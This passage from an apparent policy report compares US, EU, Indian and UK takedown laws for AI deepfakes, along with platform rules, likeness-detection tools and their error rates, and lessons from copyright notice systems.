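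The Act gives the uploader no right to file a counter-notice, though they can use the platform's own appeal procedure if it has one. A platform that removes a lawful image is protected from liability if it acted in good faith and the circumstances made the publication appear unlawful. The lack of a counter-notice makes sense for a fake nude of a schoolgirl, where restoring the image during a dispute would repeat the harm. It is riskier for adult performers, since a former partner or a competitor could falsely claim that their consensual work was non-consensual. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse, supported the criminal provisions but warned that the removal process was easy to misuse.

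Victims can't sue a platform under section 3 and have to report it to the FTC instead. The FTC began enforcement on 19 May 2026 and can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). If each missed request counted as one violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 requests would face penalties of about $53 million. The agency also told platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance and suggested giving victims a tracking number for each request.

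The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against a platform under section 3 yet. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May. Its September advice, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026), directs people to a complaint site if a platform misses the deadline. Until a case reaches court, platforms have to guess what counts as a reasonable effort to find copies.

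The Act doesn't help most of the people described in the first two sections, because it covers only intimate images. It doesn't cover a cloned singing voice, a fake novel or a scam advert with a celebrity's face. It also excludes some sexualised fakes, because its definition requires nudity or sexual conduct. An AI picture that puts a classmate in a bikini probably doesn't qualify.

### What the NO FAKES Act would add

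The NO FAKES Act (S. 4591) would extend removal duties to voices and faces in general. It would give every individual, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. The version that left committee, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), defines a digital replica as a newly created, highly realistic, computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. The definition covers sound recordings, images and video, but not a book that merely carries somebody's name.

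The right would be property, but a living person could not sell it outright or lose it in bankruptcy. They could license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed contract that describes the intended uses. The time limit partly addresses the worry that a young singer might sign away her voice for good, though ten years is a large part of most singing careers. The right would last ten years after death, and heirs who kept using the voice or likeness publicly could renew it for up to 70 years in total.

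The bill would also settle the section 230 problem, because its text classifies it as a law pertaining to intellectual property. Since it would be a federal law, section 230's exception for intellectual property laws would cover it under either court's reading.

#### Notice and removal

A notice would have to identify the person, the item and its location, and include a signature and contact details. The complainant would also have to state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that none of the bill's exclusions apply. Someone acting for the victim would have to confirm their authority under penalty of perjury. A record company with an exclusive contract could send notices and sue over replicas of its artists.

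The platform must then remove the item "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible for that provider". The bill gives no limit in hours, so removal could take minutes at a large company with staff on duty, or several days at a small one.

After processing a notice, services that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads that match the reported item's digital fingerprint. The bill requires a fingerprint precise enough to make a false match virtually impossible, so this staydown duty would apply to copies of the same file. A newly generated song in the same voice would not match, and platforms would have no general duty to look for replicas.

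The fingerprint rule also covers only copies uploaded after the platform has processed the notice. If ten accounts have already posted the same fake, the victim apparently has to report all ten. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, by contrast, covers known copies that exist when the request arrives but is unclear about later ones.

Online shops, search engines and cloud services could opt into the notice system by registering an agent. They would then have to remove reported items but would not have the fingerprint duty. The bill is less clear about music streaming services. A service such as Spotify would have the fingerprint duty only for user uploads, which the bill defines as material placed there "directly by, or at the direction of, a consumer end user". Fake songs usually arrive through a distributor. If a court decided that those songs were not user uploads, Spotify would have to act once it knew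 about a fake but would not have to catch the same file next time.

But the bill expressly covers companies that supply recordings to streaming services, which seems to include distributors such as DistroKid. These companies would generally be liable only if they knew about the replica or deliberately avoided knowing, and they could escape liability by acting promptly. The coverage of distributors might be the most useful part of the bill for a musician, since one complaint to a distributor could replace several.

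#### Exclusions and counter-notices

The exclusions cover fleeting uses and replicas in genuine news and sports coverage, documentaries, biographies, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. A documentary loses its exemption if it creates the false impression that the person took part, and none of the exclusions protect sexually explicit replicas. Labelling a replica "made with AI" is not a defence.

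The committee added an exclusion for accidental resemblance. Someone whose generated character looks like a stranger would not be liable if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the stranger has no public recognition or commercially valuable likeness. A law that protects everybody needs an exclusion like this, because almost any realistic synthetic face will look like someone.

An uploader contesting a removal must sign a counter-notice by hand in front of a notary. They must explain why the material is lawful, accept the jurisdiction of a US court and give their contact details, which the platform passes to the complainant. The platform can then choose to restore the item, but must wait at least 14 days before doing so and remove it again if the complainant sues. Copyright law also makes platforms wait, but it doesn't require a notary, and a platform that wants full protection has to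 restore the material.

These conditions would deter a scammer, but they would also deter a student who made a parody and doesn't want to give a politician's lawyers her home address. A two-week delay may also make a joke about a recent debate worthless.

#### Money

The bill sets fixed damages, which a victim receives instead of actual losses and profits if the fixed sum is larger:

- An individual who publishes a replica owes $5,000 per work.
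- A platform that made a good-faith effort to follow the procedure owes $25,000 per work if it is nevertheless liable.
- A platform that made no such effort owes $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work. It reaches that limit after 150.
- A company that is not an online service owes $25,000 per work.

A platform that keeps an item because it reasonably believes the item isn't a digital replica owes only actual damages. That protection doesn't mention a reasonable belief that the replica is parody or news. A platform that recognises a cloned voice but thinks the joke is lawful would therefore take a larger financial risk by keeping the item than one that isn't sure the voice is a clone, and either platform could avoid the risk by removing it.

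Under the bill, anyone who knowingly misrepresents in a notice that a replica is unauthorised, or that no exclusion applies, would owe at least $25,000 per notice. Failing to consider the exclusions in good faith would count as a knowing misrepresentation, so a company that sent thousands of automated notices without checking for parody would risk large penalties. The same penalties would apply to false counter-notices.

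Victims would have three years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the violation. They could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the uploader, without first persuading a judge that the claim is sound. The subpoena would help the novelist identify an anonymous seller only if the seller had also used a replica of her face or voice and the platform's records contained the seller's real name.

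### The dispute in the Senate

Sponsors introduced this version of the NO FAKES Act on 20 May 2026. The law firm Manatt counts this as the fourth time the bill has appeared in roughly three years (*Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. S&P Global (2026) reports that Hollywood, the record industry and major technology companies supported it.

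On 30 September, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked an attempt by Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, to pass it on the Senate floor. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) describes this as the latest round in their long quarrel over how to regulate AI. If the bill does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

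An objection to a quick vote is weak evidence of how a full vote would go. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'*, Cruz himself introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and the Democrat Cory Booker blocked it when Cruz asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. The bill later became law despite that objection.

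Free-speech groups have made the most detailed objections to NO FAKES. Their underlying concern is that a public figure could use a law about fraud to suppress ridicule. In opposing the 2025 version, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, argued that platforms would remove lawful speech as soon as someone complained, that filters would then keep it offline, and that the subpoena would let powerful people unmask anonymous critics.

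Supporters reply that the exclusions already protect ridicule. The RIAA, which represents US record companies, calls the bill a "measured, vetted approach" and says it will reduce costly litigation. Sen. Marsha Blackburn said in a statement from her office, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), that AI should not give scammers and predators a "free pass" to exploit someone's voice. The penalty for false notices answers the concern about ridicule more specifically, and it is much stronger than the one in copyright law.

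The objection about filters is the weakest of these when applied to the 2026 text, because the fingerprint has to identify one specific piece of material. Such a filter would not remove every impression of a president, but it could still remove a fingerprinted clip that a fact-checker uploads to explain that it is fake.

The objection about complaints is stronger. A court could apply the exclusions properly after hearing both sides, but a platform has to apply them quickly, and it risks statutory damages if it leaves material up but little if it takes material down. The $25,000 penalty would deter abuse only if uploaders were willing to sue, and many people who post satire anonymously would not be.

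### Kohls v. Bonta

California has tried requiring platforms to remove political deepfakes. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advert in which an AI clone of her voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that such videos should be illegal. That September Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls challenged them in court. Others, including the social network X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee, joined the litigation.

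One of the laws, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove certain deceptive AI material about candidates and election officials around elections, within 72 hours of a report. It also required them to look for copies of material they had already removed. The other, AB 2839, targeted the people who distributed deceptive election material. Both made some allowance for satire, but AB 2839 required it to carry a label. Judge John Mendez found that the required label would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video.

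In August 2025 Mendez struck down both laws. He held that section 230 overrode the platform duty in AB 2655 because the law would have penalised platforms for other people's posts, so he did not need to rule on whether a removal duty violated free speech. He held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment because it restricted speech based on its content and California had less restrictive ways to protect elections, including replying to false videos.

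The section 230 ruling would not stop Congress, which can make exceptions to its own statute. The First Amendment ruling might matter more to NO FAKES, because a satirist could use the same basic argument against that bill. However, the bill protects individuals from replicas rather than voters from falsehoods, and its parody exclusion doesn't depend on a label. The ruling also came from a trial judge, so it doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

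### Europe, India and the United Kingdom

#### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to online platforms in general since February 2024. It relies on other EU laws and national laws to define what is illegal, so if Denmark's deepfake bill passes, a voice clone may be unlawful there but lawful in another member state.

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability as long as it doesn't know about illegal material and acts "expeditiously" to remove it once it does. Under Article 16, anyone can send the host a notice, including a fan who hears a fake album. The notice must explain why the item is illegal, give its exact location and normally include the sender's name and email address, with a statement of good faith. It gives the host knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

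A fake advert in which a newsreader recommends a fraudulent investment should easily meet this condition, but a voice clone in a comedy song may not, because the host has to consider satire, consent and national law. The host still has to process a notice about the song in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective" way, but it doesn't automatically lose its protection by keeping the song online.

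Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise and independence. The Act sets no deadline in hours for these or other notices, and the platform still decides whether to remove the material.

The DSA protects uploaders more than any of the American rules do. The platform must give reasons for a removal, and except at the smallest companies, the uploader can complain to the platform and take the dispute to an independent body at little or no cost. Platforms must also suspend people who frequently send clearly unfounded notices. Regulators can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

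The Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor uploads, but courts can order more specific measures. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), the EU's highest court allowed national courts to order a host to remove identical copies of an unlawful defamatory post, and versions with essentially the same meaning, as long as the host doesn't have to make its own legal assessment. It's not clear how that would apply to new fakes of the same person, since the person may have consented to some of them and some may be satire.

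The same court went much further under data protection law in *Russmedia* (December 2025). Someone had used a woman's real photographs and phone number in a fake advert for sexual services on a Romanian online marketplace. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the marketplace should have identified adverts containing sensitive personal data before publication and checked whether the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's consent. The marketplace could not rely on the hosting exemption to avoid that duty.

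*Russmedia* is one of the few legal rules here that require platforms to act before anyone complains. The case concerned sensitive data on a classified adverts site, and courts have not yet decided how far the ruling extends to social networks. It is unlikely to help Campbell, because a fake folk song does not reveal sensitive data such as the singer's health or sex life.

#### India's two- and three-hour deadlines

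India has the shortest deadlines of any of these systems. Amendments to its Information Technology Rules that took effect on 20 February 2026 cut the time for removing certain material after an individual's complaint from 24 hours to two. The rule covers nudity, sexual acts and "impersonation in an electronic form", including artificially morphed images. A scam advert with a cloned face fits that description, and a fake song attributed to a real singer probably does too. The person concerned or someone acting for them can make the complaint.

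A separate deadline applies when a court or an authorised government agency orders a platform to remove unlawful material. The amendments reduced it from 36 hours to three. A platform that misses either deadline risks losing its protection from liability for users' posts.

Two hours is enough to remove an obvious fake nude if the platform has moderators available at all hours, but it is very little time to find out whether an actor approved an advert or whether a politician's cloned voice is part of a sketch. A platform that can't find out in time has a strong reason to remove the item and deal with any appeal later. The three-hour rule also lets the government make complaints, which is a particular risk for political satire.

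#### Britain's 48-hour plan

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to remove illegal material swiftly once they know about it, but sets no fixed deadline. For the most serious categories, which include intimate images shared without consent, platforms must also have systems that minimise how long the material stays online. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

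In February 2026 the UK government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report. Ministers also wanted victims to be able to report an image once and have it removed from several platforms, with new uploads of it blocked automatically. That would go further than the American 48-hour duty in preventing re-uploads, but it would still depend on matching known images. The plan doesn't cover cloned voices, fake books or ordinary scam adverts.

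The deadlines in all these laws start with a notice, a complaint or an order. In Emily Portman's case, a two-hour deadline would have started only when she complained, after a fan had found the fake album.

### The duties compared

| Law and status | Scope | Deadline | What the complainant must provide | Staydown duty | Remedy for wrongful removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, section 3 (US; enforced since 19 May 2026) | Intimate images, real or AI-generated | 48 hours from a valid request | Signature, location, contact details, good-faith statement of non-consent | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies; unclear for later uploads | No counter-notice; platform protected if it acted in good faith |
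| NO FAKES Act (US; stalled in the Senate) | Realistic replicas of a voice or visual likeness | As soon as technologically and practically feasible | Signature, identity of the person, location, contact details, good-faith statement that the use is unauthorised and not excluded | Later uploads that match a reported file, on services for user uploads | Notarised counter-notice; restoration optional; at least $25,000 for a knowingly false notice |
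| AB 2655 (California; struck down in August 2025) | Deceptive AI material about elections, on large platforms | 72 hours from a report | A report identifying the material | Copies of material already removed | No counter-notice |
| Digital Services Act (EU; in force) | Anything illegal under EU or national law | "Expeditiously" after knowledge; no fixed hours | Reasons, exact location, usually name and email, good-faith statement | No general duty; courts can order removal of identical and equivalent items | Reasons, internal complaint and independent dispute body, with exceptions for small companies |
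| Information Technology Rules (India; shorter deadlines since 20 February 2026) | Nudity, sexual acts and electronic impersonation; separately, material named in official orders | Two hours from an individual's complaint; three from an order | A complaint by the person or someone acting for them | No general duty to block every new fake | Complaint to the platform, then a government-appointed appeal committee |
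| Online Safety Act (UK; in force), with the 48-hour plan | Illegal material; the plan covers intimate images only | "Swiftly" now; 48 hours under the plan | A report that makes the platform aware of the material | Automatic blocking of known intimate images under the plan | Complaint to the platform |

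## What platform rules cover and what matching tools can find

Most complaints about AI impersonation depend on a platform's own rules. A platform can ban a fake that is legal where the victim lives, or keep one that a court might find unlawful. Its rules also determine who may complain. Finding a fake increasingly depends on matching software, which the largest platforms have begun to use on faces and voices as well as copied files.

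### The rules of four platforms

Under its privacy guidelines, YouTube treats an unauthorised clone as a privacy violation, and anyone in the world can ask it to remove AI content that looks or sounds like them. The complaint has to come from that person or their legal representative, with exceptions for children, vulnerable people and people without internet access. A close relative can complain on behalf of someone who has died, but a living person's spouse or employer can't complain for them.

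The fake must be realistic, and other people must be able to recognise who is in it. YouTube's reviewers also consider whether the video is labelled as synthetic, whether it has value as parody or public-interest material, and whether it shows a well-known person in a sensitive situation, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product. The guidelines don't rank these factors. On these factors, a labelled sketch about a senator has a good chance of staying up, while a labelled advert in which the same senator sells supplements has a much weaker case. Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, quotes Google's warning that a label does "not allow you to use someone's likeness without permission".

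Meta divides the problem among several rules. Its main impersonation rule, *Authentic Identity Representation*, bans accounts that use another person's images, name or likeness "with the aim to deceive others". A page that posts a deepfake of a politician under the page's own name doesn't obviously break this rule. Separate rules cover fraud, bullying and intimate images, but the Integrity Institute argues in its *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* that Meta has no policy for likenesses fabricated without consent, as distinct from sexually explicit ones.

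Even where Meta has a rule, it may expect the victim to report violations. In a case about a sexualised AI video of a woman, Meta's specialists left the post up but restricted it to adults. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that the post broke the company's rule on non-consensual intimate images. Meta said it had no indication the woman was "a real person" because she had not reported the video, but victims are unlikely to report posts they have never seen. Moon (2026) reports in *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* that the Board suggested ways to make reporting easier for ordinary people. In September, the Board issued two more decisions criticising Meta's handling of deepfakes, according to MediaPost's *Meta Must Do More To Protect Users From Deepfakes, Oversight Board Says* (2026).

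Labels matter more on Meta than on YouTube. On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that it would limit the reach of unlabeled realistic AI content on Facebook and Instagram. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) explains that accounts that repeatedly break the rule will also stop being recommended to new users. An uploader can make a post eligible for recommendations again by disclosing that AI made it. The uploader doesn't need the consent of the person depicted, so a label is enough to keep a fake circulating unless it breaks another rule.

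TikTok's rules come closer to requiring consent. Its community guidelines, as revised in 2025, require a label on realistic AI content. They ban some fakes even when they are labeled, including those that use a private person's likeness without permission or falsely show a public figure endorsing a product or candidate. Any user can report a video in the app.

X has the narrowest rule against synthetic media of the four platforms. In 2025, its authenticity policy covered such media only if it was shared deceptively and was likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues, endanger public safety or do serious harm. A fake song could deceive every listener without meeting that test. X is stricter about accounts. Since April 2025, parody accounts have had to start their names with a word such as "parody" or "fake".

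| Platform | Who may complain | Proof of identity | Parody and public interest | Does a label save the item? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | The person or a legal representative, with narrow exceptions | Enough detail to identify the person; government ID and selfie for likeness detection | Both weigh against removal | No, but it is one factor |
| Meta | Any user can report a post; Meta may treat the victim's own report as evidence of non-consent | Meta can ask for ID in impersonation reports | Satire generally allowed; the account rule requires an aim to deceive | Often, unless the item breaks another rule |
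| TikTok | Any user | TikTok can ask for ID in impersonation reports | Parody accounts allowed if the name makes it clear | Not for private people without permission or false endorsements |
| X | Any user | X can ask for government ID in impersonation reports | Satire allowed unless it causes significant confusion | Often, since a clear label makes deception harder to show; not for intimate images |

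### Three ways to search

StopNCII, a free service that the UK charity SWGfL launched in 2021, applies file matching to intimate images of adults, including AI fakes. The victim selects the image on her own phone or computer, which calculates a hash and sends only that hash to StopNCII. StopNCII passes it to participating platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Reddit, which check for matching images. The victim can use the service only if she knows the image exists and has a copy.

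For photographs, StopNCII uses PDQ, a method Facebook published in 2019. PDQ reduces a picture to a 256-bit hash that describes its broad pattern of light and dark. Resizing or recompressing the picture normally changes only a few of those bits, while the hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about half. Systems commonly declare a match when two hashes differ in 31 bits or fewer.

Meta keeps its own banks of hashes for material its reviewers have found to break the rules. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* concerned explicit AI images of two public figures. One image, of an American woman, was already in a bank, and Meta's system removed the new upload automatically. Meta added the other image only after the Board started examining the case.

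Content ID, which YouTube launched in 2007, searches for copied audio and video. The rights holder can block a matching video, collect its advertising revenue or just track its views. The software can recognise an extract within a longer video, and sometimes a melody in a new performance. YouTube gives direct access only to owners of a substantial body of material, so a small creator may have to go through a company that manages rights.

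Meta has a comparable tool that now alerts creators on Instagram as well as Facebook when someone re-posts their work (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta expands content protection to Instagram*). *Facebook makes it easier for creators to report impersonators* (Ammon News) notes that the Facebook tool looked for duplicate content, not for unauthorised use of a creator's likeness. The same article reports that Meta removed 20 million impersonating accounts in a year, but that process is separate from finding fakes that other accounts post.

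Likeness detection compares videos with a template of a person. Suppose a scammer generates a 30-second video of a family doctor recommending a supplement, copying her face but inventing the clothes, the room and the words. Nobody has reported the video before, so no hash list contains it. Content ID has her genuine videos as references, but the fake reuses no footage or sound from them. A template of her face could still match it.

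If the scammer had instead altered only the lips and voice in one of her real videos, Content ID might well have found the fake, because most of each frame would still be her footage.

Other platforms besides YouTube have worked on matching faces. In 2024 Meta began testing face recognition to catch scam adverts, comparing faces in suspicious adverts with public figures' profile pictures. *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that TikTok was testing a tool for creators in July. YouTube has released the most detail about how its system works.

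### YouTube's likeness detection

#### From enrolment to decision

A person enrols through YouTube Studio, the site's dashboard for creators. According to YouTube's help page, they must be at least 18 and own or manage a channel. They consent to biometric processing, then submit government identification and a short selfie video. Verification can take up to five days. YouTube builds a template of the person's face from the selfie video and images in their uploads.

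YouTube's system then searches each newly uploaded video once. It has to scan every face in the video, including children's, but YouTube says it discards the data for faces that don't match an enrolled person. Rijo notes that the system doesn't search older videos. Someone who enrols after discovering one fake therefore can't use it to find others that are already online.

Possible matches appear in a review queue, which the person can filter by views or by the uploader's subscriber count. For each match, the person can request removal on privacy grounds, send a copyright request if the video reuses their own material, or archive the match and leave the video up. The queue may also contain genuine footage, such as a clip from the person's own channel that someone else has re-posted. The privacy rules don't allow the person to have real footage removed as a fake, but a copyright request might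 get it taken down.

YouTube's operations team reviews removal requests using the same criteria as for any other privacy complaint, and may see a screenshot from the selfie to help them recognise the complainant. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* states that "detection does not guarantee removal" and that the company protects parody, even of world leaders. YouTube may also give the uploader time to trim or blur the video before reviewing the complaint, which further delays any takedown.

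The person depicted therefore no longer has to search for each fake, but still has to review each match. Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice president of creator products, told Axios (*YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators*, 2025) that creators could already request removal of face and voice fakes and that likeness detection would "scale that protection", though it scales the search for fakes much more than the decision about each match.

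A successful complaint can lead to what YouTube calls a likeness claim, which can block the video completely. In August 2026 YouTube announced four grounds on which uploaders could dispute one, as Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reports:

- the person gave explicit consent;
- the video is parody, satire or in the public interest;
- nobody altered the content or made it with AI;
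- the person doesn't appear in the video.

A reviewer should be able to settle a dispute over a false face match easily by comparing the two faces, but a dispute about satire needs editorial judgement. YouTube has not said how quickly it will review disputes or how many succeed. A likeness claim does not put a strike on the uploader's channel. This reduces the harm from a mistaken claim, but it also does less than a strike would to deter someone who uploads fakes in bulk. YouTube separately threatens to suspend accounts that violate people's privacy.

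#### Who can use it, and for what

YouTube developed the tool with Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency, and tested it on a small group that included the YouTuber MrBeast. It then widened access in stages:

- **October 2025:** YouTube opened the tool to a first group in its Partner Program, through which creators earn money. MacRumors (2025) reported that all monetised creators would have access by January 2026. MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18* puts the number eligible at four million.
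- **March 2026:** A pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists joined.
- **April 2026:** Celebrities and their agencies became eligible, even without a YouTube channel, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026).
- **May 2026:** YouTube announced access for all creators aged 18 and over. A spokesperson quoted by Android Authority said that people "just starting" would get the same protection as established creators.

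In practice, almost any adult can now qualify for the tool by opening a channel, but it is still experimental and unavailable in some countries. Teenagers can't enrol, so it doesn't help a schoolgirl whose classmates have made a fake of her.

YouTube's likeness detection tool covered only faces in May. In September the company said it would add speaking voices later in the year (Stout, *Made on YouTube 2026*). *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes voice as an additional layer to improve the accuracy of matches. A system that uses voice only to confirm a face match would not find a cloned voice reading over stock pictures. The person whose voice was cloned can still report such a video manually.

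On 4 December 2026, YouTube began offering artists and their representatives a separate tool that automatically detects AI content simulating their singing (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). The company first described the technology in September 2024. Artists can request removal or leave a match up, but *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026) reports that they can't yet earn money from a match, as they can with Content ID. This is the first tool described here that addresses the problem faced by Murphy Campbell, the folk singer whose singing was imitated on several services. However, it won't search Spotify or Apple Music, and it is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

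### Why so few removal requests?

YouTube said in March 2026 that creators had used its deepfake detection tool to flag relatively few videos for removal. Hanif told Axios that most of the material was "fairly benign or additive to their overall business" (*YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026). TechYes' *Youtube is expanding its ai deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* quotes him as saying that creators may see many matches, but "the volume of actual removal requests is really, really low".

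His explanation is plausible for the people who had access at the time. They were mostly professional creators, who may welcome a fan edit that brings them viewers. Some of their matches were also real clips, which they couldn't have removed as fakes. But YouTube seems to treat creators' decisions to leave videos up as evidence that the videos were benign. A creator might also archive a video because the form takes too long or because few people have watched it.

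Low enrolment could also keep the total number of requests down. Four million people were eligible, but YouTube has not said how many signed up, and some creators will not want to give a platform their identification and a biometric template. But if those who enrolled saw many matches and still made few requests, low enrolment can't be the whole explanation, because it would not lower the number of requests per match.

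The removal criteria might account for some of that gap. A creator who knows that YouTube protects parody and considers whether a video is labeled may not bother to report a borderline fake. YouTube could test this by publishing the number of matches, removal requests and removals, and by asking independent reviewers to examine a sample of archived videos. If many of those were scams or malicious fakes, the benign explanation would be wrong.

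The figures also leave out anything the software missed, including older videos and, at the time, every fake that used only a voice. I would not extend Hanif's explanation to politicians, or to the ordinary adults who gained access in May, since a teacher, for example, gets no extra business from a fake video of herself.

### False alerts at scale

Even a very accurate matcher produces many false alerts when it makes enough comparisons. Take some assumed figures, which are not YouTube's: people upload 10 million videos a day, each video requires one comparison with each enrolled person, and the software wrongly matches one comparison in a million. Each enrolled person would get

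10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 false alerts a day.

With a million people enrolled, the system would make 10 trillion comparisons and produce 10 million false alerts a day. If each alert took 30 seconds to check, reviewers would spend about 83,000 hours a day on false alerts.

The burden of false alerts depends heavily on how often someone is really impersonated. A celebrity with 100 fakes a day would hardly notice 10 false alerts a day. A teacher who is impersonated once a month would have to go through about 300 false alerts to find each fake, and would probably stop checking long before then.

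YouTube could require a closer resemblance before declaring a match. At one false match per billion comparisons, each person would get a false alert only every 100 days, and a million people would get 10,000 a day in total. But a stricter setting misses more fakes, especially when the face is blurred, turned away or only roughly similar. The false alerts would also be spread unevenly. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that many face-recognition algorithms had false-match rates 10 to 100 times higher for some demographic groups than for others.

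### How accurate are the detectors?

Face matching is the most reliable component. In NIST's continuing tests, the best algorithms fail to match two visa-style photographs of the same person well under 1 percent of the time, at a setting that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. The error rate assumed above is realistic for good photographs. But faces in uploaded videos are often small, badly lit or moving, and a generated face may fool a viewer without closely matching the template.

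A platform that has recognised a face still needs a synthetic-media detector to establish that the video is fake, and published tests of these detectors are much less encouraging. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, which Nuria Chandra and colleagues published in 2025, tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, leading open-source detectors scored 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial products did better, with the best reaching roughly 78 percent accuracy on video, 82 percent on images and 89 percent on audio. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reported in 2025 that none of 16 leading detectors it had tested with Korean researchers could reliably identify real-world deepfakes.

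When nearly all matches are genuine footage, a detector that is around 80 percent accurate will flag more real clips than fakes. In another example with assumed figures, a creator has 1,000 correct face matches, of which 990 are real clips and 10 are fakes. A detector that classifies 80 percent of each correctly would flag 8 of the fakes and 198 of the real clips. About 4 percent of the flagged videos would be fake, and the detector would miss the other two fakes.

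Human reviewers can't reliably correct these errors by ear. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 percent of the time, and identified a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time.

These tests don't measure YouTube's own system, and the company does not appear to have published error rates for it. The system may do better because it has a verified reference for each person and can be retrained on the matches they review. Fakes have also changed since those in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* were made about two years ago, so a detector's score on that set is a poor guide to its performance on a video generated in December 2026.

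## What two decades of copyright notices show

Platforms have only a few years' experience with complaints about cloned voices and faces, but they have handled copyright notices since the late 1990s. Google alone has received nearly 18 billion requests to remove search results on copyright grounds. Researchers have read samples of these requests and interviewed the companies that send and process them. The most detailed studies use data from 2013 or earlier and deal mainly with pirated music, films and software, so they are best read as a history of how one takedown system handled very large numbers of notices.

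### From hundreds of notices to billions

Copyright owners originally sent most notices themselves. Google received only 734 between March 2002 and August 2005, according to a 2006 study by Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter that Erickson and Kretschmer review. Urban and Quilter read all 876 notices then in a public archive, now called Lumen, to which Google and a few other companies voluntarily send copies. Nearly 10 percent failed to meet the legal requirements, and another 31 percent raised serious questions about the copyright claim itself, so inaccurate notices were common well before software began sending them.

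In a 2014 study of more than 500,000 notices, legal scholar Daniel Seng found that Google received 4,275 notices in 2009 and 441,370 in 2012. One notice can list thousands of web addresses, and the 2012 notices contained over 54 million removal requests. Urban and colleagues explain that large copyright owners had begun to hire companies whose software searched the web for titles and artists' names and sent notices automatically. Individuals also sent more notices than before, but they accounted for only 0.2 percent of the requests in 2012.

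The growth has continued. The copyright news site TorrentFreak reports that Google Search processed over five billion takedown requests in 2025, and that many of the addresses had never been in Google's index. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* attributes the surge to automated reporting. The total therefore reflects how easily software can send requests more than how much pirated material people can find.

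A few organisations send most copyright takedown notices. Link-Busters, a Dutch company that works for book publishers, has sent Google more than 6.5 billion requests, over a third of all it has received and more than four times as many as the next-largest sender, according to TorrentFreak's *Google’s Top DMCA Sender Plateaus at 70 Million Takedowns Per Week*. A 2018 study by Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren, which Erickson and Kretschmer also review, found an even stronger concentration on a smaller scale, with a single entity sending 65 percent of the notices in the sample.

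### Three ways of handling the load

Urban and colleagues interviewed 29 online services and six major senders of notices for their 2016 report. They began with the 100 most visited websites in the United States and asked respondents to suggest others. Fifteen of the services had fewer than 100 employees and eight had 500 or more. Nearly all respondents insisted on confidentiality. The researchers did not interview uploaders or small copyright owners, so the interview results mostly reflect the views of companies.

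Most of the services still handled notices by hand, which the researchers call "DMCA Classic". Nine had received fewer than 100 notices in 2013, and most employed one to three people full-time to review them. Staff spent most of their time on a few hard cases, and at one large company up to fifteen people might look at a difficult request. Manual review can be strict. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, refused 76 percent of the 21 requests it reported for 2014, and Reddit refused 62 percent of 176.

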